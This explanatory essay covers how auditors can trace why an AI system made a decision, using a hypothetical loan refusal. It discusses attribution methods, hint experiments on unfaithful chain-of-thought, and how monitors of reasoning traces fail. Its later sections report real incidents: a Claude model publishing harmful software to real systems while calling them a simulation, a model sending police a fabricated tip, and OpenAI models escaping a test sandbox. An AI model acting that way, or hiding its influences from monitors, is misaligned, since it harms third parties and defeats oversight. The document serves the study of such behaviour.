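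It is also hard to check whether an attribution method works. One test is to retrain small models on random subsets of the data and compare their answers with the method's predictions. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* instead uses models trained on invented facts. A model could have learned such a fact only from the documents that state it, so the researchers know in advance which documents the method should identify. No one knows this for a common belief about lending, which a model could have learned from thousands of documents.

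### Matching text in the training data

OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds passages in a model's training data that match parts of its answer word for word. It works with the institute's OLMo models, whose training data are public, and searches trillions of tokens within seconds. A reader can use the matches to check a claim or to discover that the model has repeated somebody's text.

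A match shows that the training data contained the same words, but it doesn't show that they caused the answer. If 3,000 documents contain the phrase "debt ratio above 40%", OLMoTrace can display a few of them, but retraining the model without those few probably wouldn't change the answer. The model might also have put the phrase together from its parts even if no document had contained it.

A document can also influence an answer without sharing any wording with it. The model that cited a missing credit history in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues may have learned to associate certain neighbourhoods with credit trouble from news reports, court records and property listings, which need not contain the phrase "credit history". A search for the wording of the refusal would find ordinary texts about credit and miss the documents that influenced it.

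Removing documents one at a time would probably miss them too, because each contributes so little. To find the influence, someone would have to train the model without a whole group of documents, such as all those that describe certain neighbourhoods. The auditor can show that the association affected the applicant without knowing where it came from, by changing the neighbourhood in her file. The source matters more to the developer, who has to decide how to correct the model.

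A bank could carry out the ideal test itself in one case, when it has adapted an open-weight model by training it further on a few thousand of its own past decisions. If the loan officers at one branch used to count neighbourhoods against applicants, the bank can repeat that further training without the branch's decisions, several times with different random seeds, and see whether the refusal rate for her file changes. It can do this only if it has kept the training examples, the settings and the model it started from.

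## Reasoning traces and the model's internal activity as evidence

If the loan assistant reasons before it answers, the bank may also have the reasoning trace as a record of the refusal. The trace is better evidence than an explanation requested afterwards, because the model wrote it before anyone complained and calculated its recommendation partly from it. Suppose the trace works through the debt ratio, the 40% limit and the missed payment, and never mentions the neighbourhood. The bank can safely conclude that the neighbourhood played no part only if models reliably mention whatever influences them.

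### The hint experiment

Researchers measure how often traces omit an influence by planting one:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a sentence about what a Stanford professor believes.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer switches to the option in the hint.
4. Count how many of the traces in those cases acknowledge the hint.

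The third step shows which input influenced the answer, which a decision log does not. The two prompts differ only in the hint, so the researchers know before reading the trace that the hint influenced the answer.

The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the experiment to 12 open models, with 498 questions, six kinds of hint and 41,832 runs. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs, and a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of those traces. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size.

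The kind of hint mattered a great deal:

| What the hint told the model | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Somebody obtained this option from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

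Models were more likely to acknowledge using a stolen answer key than to acknowledge following another person's opinion. Young also cites an experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This is discouraging for the loan case, because a caseworker's passing remark is much more like the professor's opinion than like a stolen key.

The percentages depend on the test as well as the model. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time in Young's experiment, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader criterion, and the provider may have updated the model. Young also ran each version of a question only once, so a few of the changed answers may have been due to chance. Even so, the best model in the experiment failed to mention the hint in about one case in ten, which is too often for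 an auditor to treat a missing mention as proof that the hint had no influence.

### Logs without the trace

Many organisations log only the final answer. To see what they lose, Young searched the traces and the answers separately for words connected with each hint, such as "professor". Averaged across the models, about 87.5% of the traces contained such a word but only about 28.6% of the answers did. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, sorted 10,506 cases in which the model followed the hint:

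| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Trace does not | 0.5% | 11.8% |

An auditor who read only the answers would have found a mention of the hint in about a third of the cases, compared with 88% for one who also read the traces. In the most extreme case, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, none of the 819 answers mentioned the hint, although 93.0% of the traces did.

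The word search was crude because its lists included ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which a long trace may well contain for other reasons. False matches can't explain the whole gap, though. The judge model, which had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint, still found an acknowledgement in 84.9% of GPT-OSS-120B's traces.

Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement in their answers. A less sinister explanation is that the prompt asked for one option out of four, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning, including the harmless parts. Either way, a bank that keeps only the loan assistant's one-line reason leaves the auditor without the text most likely to mention the neighbourhood.

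A bank should therefore store the trace with the decision, even though this adds more personal data to an already sensitive file. If the trace describes the applicant's district as one with many defaults, the auditor knows what to test first. The mention doesn't show whether the district influenced the decision, because the model might bring it up only to dismiss it as irrelevant under the policy, or dismiss it in the trace and still refuse more often because of it. The auditor still has to remove the sentence about the district from the applicant's file and rerun the assistant.

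### Is an incomplete trace unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to how researchers interpret hint experiments. A trace compresses an enormous calculation into a few paragraphs, so it must leave things out. They argue that a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since what it contains may still reflect how the model reached its answer.

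Researchers took reasoning traces that had failed the hint test, from three small models, and put them through other tests. In one, they replaced the whole trace with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. In another, they trained the model to unlearn a single step of the reasoning and checked again. For some models, more than half of the failed traces passed one of these tests.

This shows that the traces influenced the answers. But an auditor also wants to know whether anything else did, and neither test measures that. Even if the assistant's paragraph about the debt ratio contributed to the refusal, the neighbourhood could have contributed too.

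Zaman and Srivastava also generated many traces for each question and counted how often at least one of them mentioned the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the figure for Google's gemma-3-4b rose to nearly 90% with 16 traces, while the other two models stayed below 50%. Extra traces made little difference when the hint was in the metadata or the formatting of the question. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the increase as a sign of incompleteness, arguing that a truly unfaithful model would not mention the hint however many traces it generated.

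That inference seems too generous. If a model mentions a hint in 10% of its traces, the chance that at least one of 16 independent traces mentions it is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. Such a model would score well on this measure even though a single trace, which is all the applicant's log contains, would omit the hint 90% of the time. The method is more useful for finding possible influences that the logged trace omits. An auditor can have the assistant write 16 new traces for the same file and compare them with the logged one.

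Their most interesting result comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates an input's effect through the trace from its direct effect. They found that a hint can influence the answer through the trace even if the trace never mentions the hint. In the loan case, the remark about the neighbourhood might lead the assistant to describe the applicant's overtime pay as unreliable. That description would then contribute to the refusal, and nobody reading it would connect it to the neighbourhood.

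An auditor could look for this by mixing files and traces. Suppose the assistant writes one set of traces with the remark in the file and another set without it, and the auditor supplies them to the model with either version of the file:

| File | Traces | Refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| With the remark | Written with the remark | 80 |
| Without the remark | Written with the remark | 75 |
| With the remark | Written without the remark | 45 |
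| Without the remark | Written without the remark | 40 |

In these invented figures, the remark raises refusals by 40. Changing only the file accounts for 5 of them and changing only the traces accounts for 35, so most of the effect comes through the reasoning. The auditor would then compare the two sets of traces to find what the remark changed, such as how they describe the overtime pay. This test requires a model that accepts a trace written in advance, which in practice usually means an open-weight one.

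Zaman and Srivastava claim only that a trace's failure to mention an input does not prove the trace unfaithful. They don't claim that all traces are faithful. This distinction is of little help to a bank, because American law requires it to state the principal reasons for refusing credit. If the applicant's neighbourhood was one of those reasons, a trace that omits it doesn't help the bank state that reason, whether we call the trace incomplete or unfaithful.

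### Disagreement between the measures

Young also scored the same 10,276 cases by searching for telltale words and having three judge models vote on the unclear cases. This method gave an overall rate of 82.6%, compared with 69.7% under the first. The ranking of the models also changed, with Qwen3.5-27B moving from seventh (68.3%) to first (98.9%).

The word search counts any mention of the hint, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on it. For the professor's opinion, the word search gave 97.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 53.9%. Apparently the models nearly always mentioned the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 often did not count the mention as reliance. An auditor reading the loan assistant's trace also has to distinguish mention from reliance, and will sometimes get it wrong.

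Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, try to avoid planted hints altogether. They require three things of a faithful trace:

- **Sufficiency.** A reader could predict the answer from the trace alone.
- **Completeness.** For anyone who has the trace, the prompt adds no further information about the answer.
- **Necessity.** Changing the trace would change the answer.

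In the mixed-file test above, completeness fails slightly, because the remark in the file still changes 5 refusals in 100 when the traces stay the same. If that number were zero, the traces could meet all three requirements even while the neighbourhood caused 35 refusals in 100. The requirements concern whether the influence passes through the trace, but a reader may not recognise it there.

Jia and colleagues tested their measures on two models whose traces differed clearly. Four frontier models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged hints in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. One measure of necessity, which compares the model's answer probabilities with and without access to the trace, ranked the two models in the wrong order. Measures based on gradients, which estimate how sensitive the answer is to each token, ranked them correctly. But with only two models, a measure has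 an even chance of ranking them correctly by luck, so this result is better evidence against the first measure than for the others.

Some auditors may prefer to check only whether the trace is a sound argument, ignoring how the model reached its answer, but this is harder than it sounds. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial word problems in which software can verify every step. On problems of the same length as those in training, correct answers almost always came with valid traces. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid traces. More than half of those invalid traces had the right form and correct arithmetic but used the wrong quantity at some step, for example a different quantity that happened to have the same value as the right one.

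The paper does not measure faithfulness, and its models are far smaller than any a bank would use. But the errors are the kind a human reviewer misses. A loan assistant could take the applicant's monthly payments from an old credit report, still arrive at 43% because the payments hadn't changed, and leave a trace that reads well.

### GPT-6 Astra's shorter traces

If the bank's assistant runs on GPT-6 Astra, its traces are probably less informative than those of the model Astra replaced. OpenAI tests monitorability, which is how well a reader of the trace can tell what a model is doing and why. OpenAI gives Astra a task, then puts a question about Astra's behaviour to another model, called the monitor. Some tests resemble the hint experiment, in that OpenAI changes something in the task and the monitor has to say whether the change influenced Astra's answer.

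The score combines two rates, and in its usual form multiplies them:

score = share of real cases the monitor detects × share of other cases it correctly clears

A monitor that detects 80% of the real cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72. One that always raises an alarm scores 0 because, although it detects every real case, it clears none of the others.

OpenAI found that monitors reading only the traces did worse with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across most trace lengths. The tests used ordinary conditions, in which nobody encouraged the model to evade the monitor. Most of the decline occurred because Astra's traces were shorter, often leaving out the evidence the monitor needed, and were more often empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared traces of similar length, the gap between the models mostly closed for longer ones.

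The gap remained in one set of health questions, where OpenAI varied whether the prompt included a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the trace contained what looked like an independent reason for them. This result should worry a lender most, because the caseworker's remark could shift the recommendation in the same way while only the debt ratio appears in the trace.

Astra's final answers, however, were more informative than its predecessor's, because they mentioned the patient's opinion more often in the same health questions. Young found the opposite in open models, whose answers left out what the traces contained, so an auditor can't decide in advance whether to keep the traces or the answers. In most comparisons, monitors that saw everything Astra wrote and did still performed worse than they had with GPT-5.6 Sol.

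Astra's traces may be shorter partly because it needs them less. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra can solve half of the mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Comparing one ratio with one threshold is much easier than these problems, so a loan assistant may be able to reach its recommendation before it writes anything.

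Another possible reason is Astra's architecture. An ordinary language model passes each token through its layers once. A looped model, also known as a recurrent-depth model, repeats some of its layers before producing the next token, so it can do more computation without writing anything down. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) describes reports that OpenAI used this design for part of Astra. Several safety experts told *Fortune* that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

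OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, answered that the company had limited its use of the technique to keep the reasoning legible, and that monitoring could become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. According to *What Is a Looped Transformer?*, a software vendor's explainer, he also put the depth of Astra's calculation "within a factor of two of GPT-4". *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) notes that OpenAI had not categorically confirmed the design as of November 2026. Auditors can use the test results without that confirmation, because the results describe Astra's traces whatever caused the change.

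Switching to another provider might not help. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind considers its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, though still legible, and that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. They examined what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026 on five points:

| What a developer should disclose | Result for each of the three |
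|---|---|
| Outside access to raw traces, and details of the architecture | Partial |
| How easily a person can read the traces | Partial |
| How faithful the traces are | Partial |
| How much harmful behaviour the monitor misses | Partial |
| How much the traces help a monitor that already sees the model's actions | Full |

The three companies' traces may differ in quality despite the identical results. Each company uses its own tests and definitions, so a bank can't compare the scores. Davies and Bearman also warn that a hint experiment detects only one kind of unfaithful trace, in which the model makes up a justification for an answer it already has. Researchers have to alter the trace to find out whether the words merely accompany a calculation that happens elsewhere, and paraphrase it to find out whether the exact wording carries hidden information. None of the three companies publishes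 results for the full set of tests.

### Raw traces, summaries and empty fields

A bank can store a trace only if the provider returns it. A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own servers gets the full text. OpenAI, by contrast, has withheld the raw traces of its reasoning models from ordinary customers since it released the first one in 2024, and offers summaries instead. Google and Anthropic moved most customers from raw traces to summaries in 2025.

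Providers have some good reasons to show summaries instead of raw traces. Competitors can train their own models on raw traces, and a trace may contain dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. But if a summary doesn't mention the neighbourhood, an auditor can't tell from the summary alone whether the neighbourhood had no influence, the trace omitted it, or the summary dropped it.

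Sometimes there isn't even a summary. When the AI Security Institute tested Astra through the interface that customers use, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing in long simulated cyberattacks. Fewer may be missing for loan applications, which are much shorter tasks, but the bank should check. Its log should also record whether each trace is raw, summarised or absent. Otherwise an auditor who finds an empty field can't tell whether the model wrote no reasoning or the provider didn't return it.

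Davies and Bearman want developers to give raw traces to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers, and to evaluators who work inside the company. Several developers shared raw traces with the evaluation organisation METR for a risk assessment in early 2026, and Google DeepMind has said it may grant such access for specific purposes. But even specialists don't always get access. When Apollo Research tested Astra, it did not have the traces of GPT-5.6 Sol and had to use an older model for comparison.

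A financial regulator might qualify under this proposal, but a bank's own auditor probably would not. The bank could ask the provider to keep the raw trace of each refusal and release it to the regulator on request. Ojewale and colleagues' signed pointers would suit this arrangement because they link a bank's log to an entry in the provider's log.

### Activation patching

Researchers can also study the model's calculations directly. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes Pachocki naming "activation monitoring" as one way to make up for less informative traces. Activations are the numbers a model calculates for each token at each of its layers. They exist only while the model is running, and an ordinary decision log doesn't include them. However, anyone with the weights and the logged context can recalculate them.

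Reading activations can show that information about the neighbourhood was present inside the model, which doesn't prove that it made a difference. Activation patching goes further by changing the activations:

1. Run the model on the applicant's file and save the activations.
2. Run it on a copy of the file that names an average neighbourhood, in the same number of tokens.
3. Run the copy again, but overwrite the activations at one layer and one token with those saved from the original file.
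4. See how far the probability of refusal moves back towards its original value.

The result is usually a proportion:

share restored = (P patched − P copy) / (P original − P copy)

If the probability of refusal is 70% for the original file, 52% for the copy and 61% after patching, then patching restores 9 of the 18 percentage points lost, or half. Repeating this for every layer and token shows where in the model the neighbourhood has its effect. Meng, Bau and colleagues used a version of this method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to find where a model recalls facts such as the location of Seattle's Space Needle. They traced much of the effect to the middle layers, at the last token of the landmark's name.

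Patching tests influence because it changes something and observes what happens. But like removing one passage at a time, it can miss an influence when the model has redundancy. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how the small model GPT-2 completes a sentence about two people with the right name. When they disabled the attention heads that supplied the name, other heads supplied it instead. So if patching one location changes nothing, that location may still normally contribute to the output, because another part of the model may be compensating.

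The method also works best on the probability of a single token. If the assistant writes a thousand tokens of reasoning before the word "refuse", the auditor has to hold that reasoning fixed, which has the same drawback as it does in context attribution. Overwriting a few numbers can put the model into a state that no real file would produce.

Patching is of limited help with the applicant's complaint. From the first two runs, which involve no patching, the auditor already learns that the neighbourhood raised the probability of refusal by 18 percentage points. The third run helps to explain how. If overwriting the activations at the words about overtime pay restores most of the difference, the neighbourhood probably changed how the model assessed her income. A developer who wants to repair the model needs to know that, but the applicant mainly needs to know how much the neighbourhood raised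 her probability of refusal.

### Anthropic's attribution graphs

Patching can show that a location in the model matters, but not what the numbers there represent. In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, which describes a method that tries to show both. They trained a simpler network to imitate parts of a language model using features, which are units that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, in which arrows show how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer.

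In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph ran from Dallas through features for Texas to the answer, Austin. They checked this by replacing the Texas features with ones for California, and the model answered Sacramento.

Two other examples show how far a model's explanation can differ from its calculation. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of the calculation estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done this, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one. In a harder problem, the model had to multiply a cosine by 5, and the prompt mentioned that the user had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. According to the graph, it had obtained this number by working backwards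 from the user's 4. Its written reasoning looked as if it had calculated the cosine directly, so an auditor who read only that would have had no reason to suspect that it had used the user's answer.

These examples are among the clearest demonstrations that a trace can mislead, but they come from cases where the method worked. Anthropic reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried. The imitation network predicted the same next token as the real model only about half the time. To correct for this, the researchers added error terms to each graph, which make the total match but have no interpretation. If much of the decision to refuse the applicant depended on these terms, the graph would leave that part unexplained.

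The original method also takes the model's attention as given, so it can show that information from the sentence about the neighbourhood reached the recommendation, but not why the model drew on that sentence rather than another. Understanding a graph took a few hours even for prompts of a few dozen words, and a loan file has thousands of words. An auditor with the same few hours would learn more by rerunning the assistant on altered files.

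### Translating activations into text

Some tools describe a model's activations in ordinary language instead of a graph. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trained a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. An auditor could use such a tool to ask what the loan assistant had inferred about the applicant just before it recommended refusal. The answer might be that she lives in a poor district, even if the assistant never wrote this down.

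But the translator is a language model, so it can produce a plausible answer that the activations don't support. The auditor can test it on files with known differences, such as by changing only the neighbourhood and checking whether the description changes to match. If the translator passes, the auditor knows only that the assistant had represented the neighbourhood internally. To find out whether the refusal depended on the neighbourhood, the auditor has to remove it from the file.

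A tool that is sometimes wrong can still be useful for choosing which refusals to examine. A bank with 10,000 refusals a year can't run hundreds of tests on each, but it could run the translator on all of them and test the 200 where its output mentions a neighbourhood. If the bank rents its model, only the provider can run the translator.

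## Reconstructing what an agent did over many steps

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, sometimes for hours. It sends a request to a tool, such as a credit bureau's database, reads the reply and decides what to do next. Whatever it writes becomes part of the context for later steps, so an input can affect the outcome through what the model wrote about it, even after the input itself has left the context.

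### An error that travels through a summary

Suppose the bank's assistant handles the loan application in four steps:

1. It reads the application form and requests a credit report.
2. The credit bureau returns a report that includes another person's missed payment.
3. The assistant summarises the form and the report. The summary gives a debt ratio of 43% and calls the applicant's repayment record "unreliable".
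4. The software clears the context to save space. The assistant now receives only the summary and its standing instructions, which include the lending policy, and it recommends refusal.

In step 4, the assistant can't apply the policy's lenient rule on single missed payments because the summary doesn't mention a missed payment. An auditor with a perfect log of step 4 would see everything the model received at that point, but not the credit report.

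To measure what the bureau's error did, the auditor has to decide where to restart the run. These refusal rates are invented:

| Credit report | Summary | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| As logged | As logged | 80% |
| Corrected | As logged | 80% |
| As logged | Written afresh each time | 70% |
| Corrected | Written afresh each time | 40% |

When the assistant writes a new summary each time, the error in the report raises the refusal rate from 40% to 70%. When the logged summary is reused, correcting the report has no effect, because the last step never reads the report. An auditor who ran only the second test would wrongly conclude that the error was harmless. The logged summary also leads to refusal more often than a typical one, so its wording also made refusal more likely.

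As with any replay, the auditor needs the bureau's original reply. But once an altered run departs from the original, even a complete log won't contain replies to the assistant's new requests. For example, if the assistant is given a clean report, it might ask the applicant's employer to confirm her salary, which it never did in the original run. The auditor can then either send the request to the real tool, which might return newer data or trigger a real action, or make up a plausible reply.

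Exact replay also gets harder as runs get longer. One agent run that Anthropic investigated in 2026 had 1,881 actions. If each action had a 99.9% chance of coming out the same in a replay, the whole run would match only about 15% of the time. Some serving software offers deterministic modes, which are more useful for replaying long agent runs than for a single answer.

### Following attribution backwards

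Most context attribution methods score all the earlier text in one pass, so in the loan case they would probably credit the summary and stop there. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, repeat the scoring instead:

1. Score each earlier message for its contribution to the sentence in question, and keep up to three of the strongest.
2. If a message came from the user or the standing instructions, stop there.
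3. If it came from a tool, move to the request that called the tool.
4. If the model wrote it, score the messages before it in the same way.

In one example, an airline's assistant tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. A single pass gives the highest score to the previous message, which confirms the cancellation and doesn't mention insurance. Working backwards leads to the customer's health problem and to a booking record that listed the insurance.

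The result is a graph with an arrow from each message to the ones it depended on. The loan case has five arrows. The recommendation depends on the summary, the summary on the form and the report, the report on the request, and the request on the form. Tang and colleagues compare a method's arrows with a reference graph. Precision is the share of the method's arrows that are right, and recall is the share of the right arrows that it found. Edge F1 combines them:

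edge F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A method that finds only one of the five arrows, the one from the recommendation to the summary, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, which gives an edge F1 of 0.33. It would score 0.89 if it found four of the arrows and no wrong ones.

Source recall is the share of the original sources that the method reaches. A source here is a message with no arrows leading on from it, so the application form counts and the credit report does not. A method could have perfect source recall without visiting the credit report, where the error entered, so edge F1 is the better guide for an auditor.

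Tang and colleagues tried several scoring methods, including ContextCite, which estimates each sentence's contribution by removing random subsets of the text. On one set of conversations, with the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B, working backwards raised source recall from 41.6% to 85.7% (41.0% to 84.5% in the paper's results table). Edge F1 rose 28.4 points, from 38.6% to 67.0%. The fixed rule that links a tool's reply to the request behind it added 17.3 of those points, and tracing the model's own messages added 11.1. A bank could get the first gain without any attribution by logging each request with its reply.

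Each scoring call with ContextCite runs the model 64 times. Tracing the loan refusal would take 192 runs, because the recommendation, the summary and the request each need a call. In the experiments, a trace took 23.3 seconds on average for the shorter conversations and 70.0 seconds for the longer ones, and the slowest took almost 14 minutes. Scoring by the model's attention weights took about one second and found more of the sources.

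These results are less informative about influence than they look. Language models drew the reference graphs. Three of the researchers reviewed an early version of 100 of them, and people settled the 1.1% of cases in which no two models agreed. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure agreement with these graphs, not with what happened inside the model. They also tested a method that compares only the wording of messages, without using any model's calculations. Working backwards, it still found 80.7% of the sources in the shorter conversations. High source recall therefore mostly shows that a method can find where a piece of information first appeared.

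In the longer conversations, GPT-4.1 wrote the assistant's messages but small open models calculated the scores, so the scores describe what would have influenced the small models. Tang and colleagues found the same ranking of methods when each model scored its own conversations. This supports the comparison of methods but doesn't validate the trace of any one decision by GPT-4.1.

A trace can also mislead when every arrow in it is correct, because after the first step the method explains each message as a whole rather than the part that mattered. If the debt ratio alone had led to the refusal, the trace would still run from the recommendation to the summary and on to the report with the false missed payment, even though correcting the report would not change the refusal. The trace helps the auditor choose what to test, but to find out whether the report affected the refusal, the auditor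 still has to correct it and rerun the assistant from step 3.

### Which step caused the failure?

An auditor may already know that an agent's result was wrong and want to find the step responsible. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and colleagues tested how well language models can do this. They collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, and people marked the decisive mistake in each log, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the exact step was right 14.2% of the time.

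Current models may well do better than those of early 2025. But the definition is counterfactual, so people and models reading a log have to imagine how the run would have gone if somebody had corrected the step. This may be why AUDITA, the method for finding the agent that caused a failure, beat other methods only where it could rerun the system.

Choosing the earliest step can also draw attention away from a later mistake. In the loan case, the decisive mistake is the bureau's false entry, but the assistant also turned one missed payment into an "unreliable" record, and it would do the same to an applicant who really had missed one. The applicant needs the bureau to correct its file, and the bank needs to change how the assistant writes summaries, so a report that names only one step would help only one of them.

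### Anthropic's search for a motive

Some of the most detailed public investigations of agent logs concern cybersecurity tests that went wrong. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected.

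Even finding the runs was difficult. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found the three incidents but missed a group of transcripts that also had internet access. A fourth incident, from January, was discovered only in August because the first search hadn't covered its records. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A simple filter selected 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those without finding another case as serious.

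The run that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software in a public repository, where 15 outside systems installed it. Its reasoning trace repeatedly described the surroundings as a simulation. In July, the company took this more or less at face value and said the models appeared to have believed that their targets were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. By then it had used four methods:

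| Method | Result for Mythos 5 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the reasoning trace | Clearly recognised a sign of the real internet only three times | A trace may leave things out |
| Pausing the run and asking the model | Admitted possible harm in 13% of answers, or 27% when the question was a "private" note | Answers depend on the wording |
| Interpreting the model's activations | Weak signs that its statements were more confident than its internal state | The tools can produce false descriptions |
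| Editing the transcript and rerunning from there | Evidence of a real network changed what it wrote, but hardly what it did | Simulated tool replies may be unrealistic |

The investigators also showed each tool reply from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the replies came from real systems. So the model could recognise the evidence, but something in its accumulated context led it to read that evidence differently during the incident.

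The edited reruns tested whether the model's stated belief that it was in a simulation affected its actions. At one point just before a harmful step, stronger evidence that the network was real made the model more likely to write that its target might be real. The share of runs in which it did so rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed near 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live stopped it from taking the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs. The belief in a simulation therefore explains some of the model's behavior, but much less than the trace suggests.

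The model's own earlier output seems to have been a strong influence. When the investigators inserted a reminder to stay within the task at the end of the context, the model stopped 90% of the time, compared with 40% when they put the reminder three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model tends to continue what it has already been doing.

The run also contains a real example of a summary like the loan assistant's. Twice, the context grew too long and the software compacted it, replacing earlier text with a shorter version. Just before the second compaction, the model almost never acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems, but just afterwards it did so in about 40% of answers. Anthropic reports this jump without establishing its cause. An auditor could investigate it only with the text from both before and after the compaction, and a log that keeps only the latest context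 would have lost the earlier text.

A single log can also make a model look better than it is. Another of the models, an internal research model, stopped its attack once it realised that the target was real. When the investigators reran the transcript, it kept attacking in most of the other continuations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, so someone who read only one of the other 34 would have had no reason for concern.

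Of the four methods, Anthropic says it most trusts the reasoning and the answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That is surprising after the mistake in July. Edited reruns are better evidence of what influenced an action, though they have limits. They kept the model's earlier misconduct in the context, which may have encouraged more of it, and language models graded most of the results.

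Anthropic's investigation did not establish whether the model's misreading was honest. The company found no evidence that Mythos 5 knew its reasoning was misleading, but the model contradicted itself when questioned, so its answers can't all have been honest reports of what it believed. The company also did not find a single cause in the model's training.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

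In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases, such as models that submitted sensitive forms on real websites. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It came upon a page about an unsolved murder and sent the police a tip. In the tip, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes from Anthropic's report, the model wrote that it had seen "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the web page contained no description.

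The record of this run contains the instructions, which barred the model from logging in or entering personal data but did not rule out submitting forms. By comparing the description with the page, a reader can also establish that the model made it up. Attribution would help little with that detail, because no passage in the context could have supplied it. The log can't show why the model invented a witness instead of choosing a harmless task. It also can't show whether one more sentence in the instructions would have prevented this, which somebody would have to test by adding the sentence and running the task again.

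The model sent the tip on 18 July. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in their website's records, marked as spam. Both organisations had held a record of the tip for weeks, and the police called the delay unacceptable. The police record was still useful because it confirmed Anthropic's account from a source the company did not control.

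### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Also in July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, in an incident that affected Hugging Face. METR carried out a brief independent investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI believes its system for monitoring reasoning traces would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

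That may be true, but it is the company's own estimate of the result of a test that never took place. Anthropic did run such a test on its own incidents. Monitors that read the reasoning afterwards caught the other incidents but missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that its environment was simulated. An auditor who relies on a language model to read traces could be misled in the same way.

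Auditing is harder when several agents work together. A message from one agent to another is intermediate text, like the loan assistant's summary, and the two agents' logs may sit in different systems. To follow an error from one agent to the other, the auditor needs a shared identifier for each message. Tokengeist's test conversations include none between several agents, so they don't show whether it can handle this.

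### Logging the influence of retrieved information

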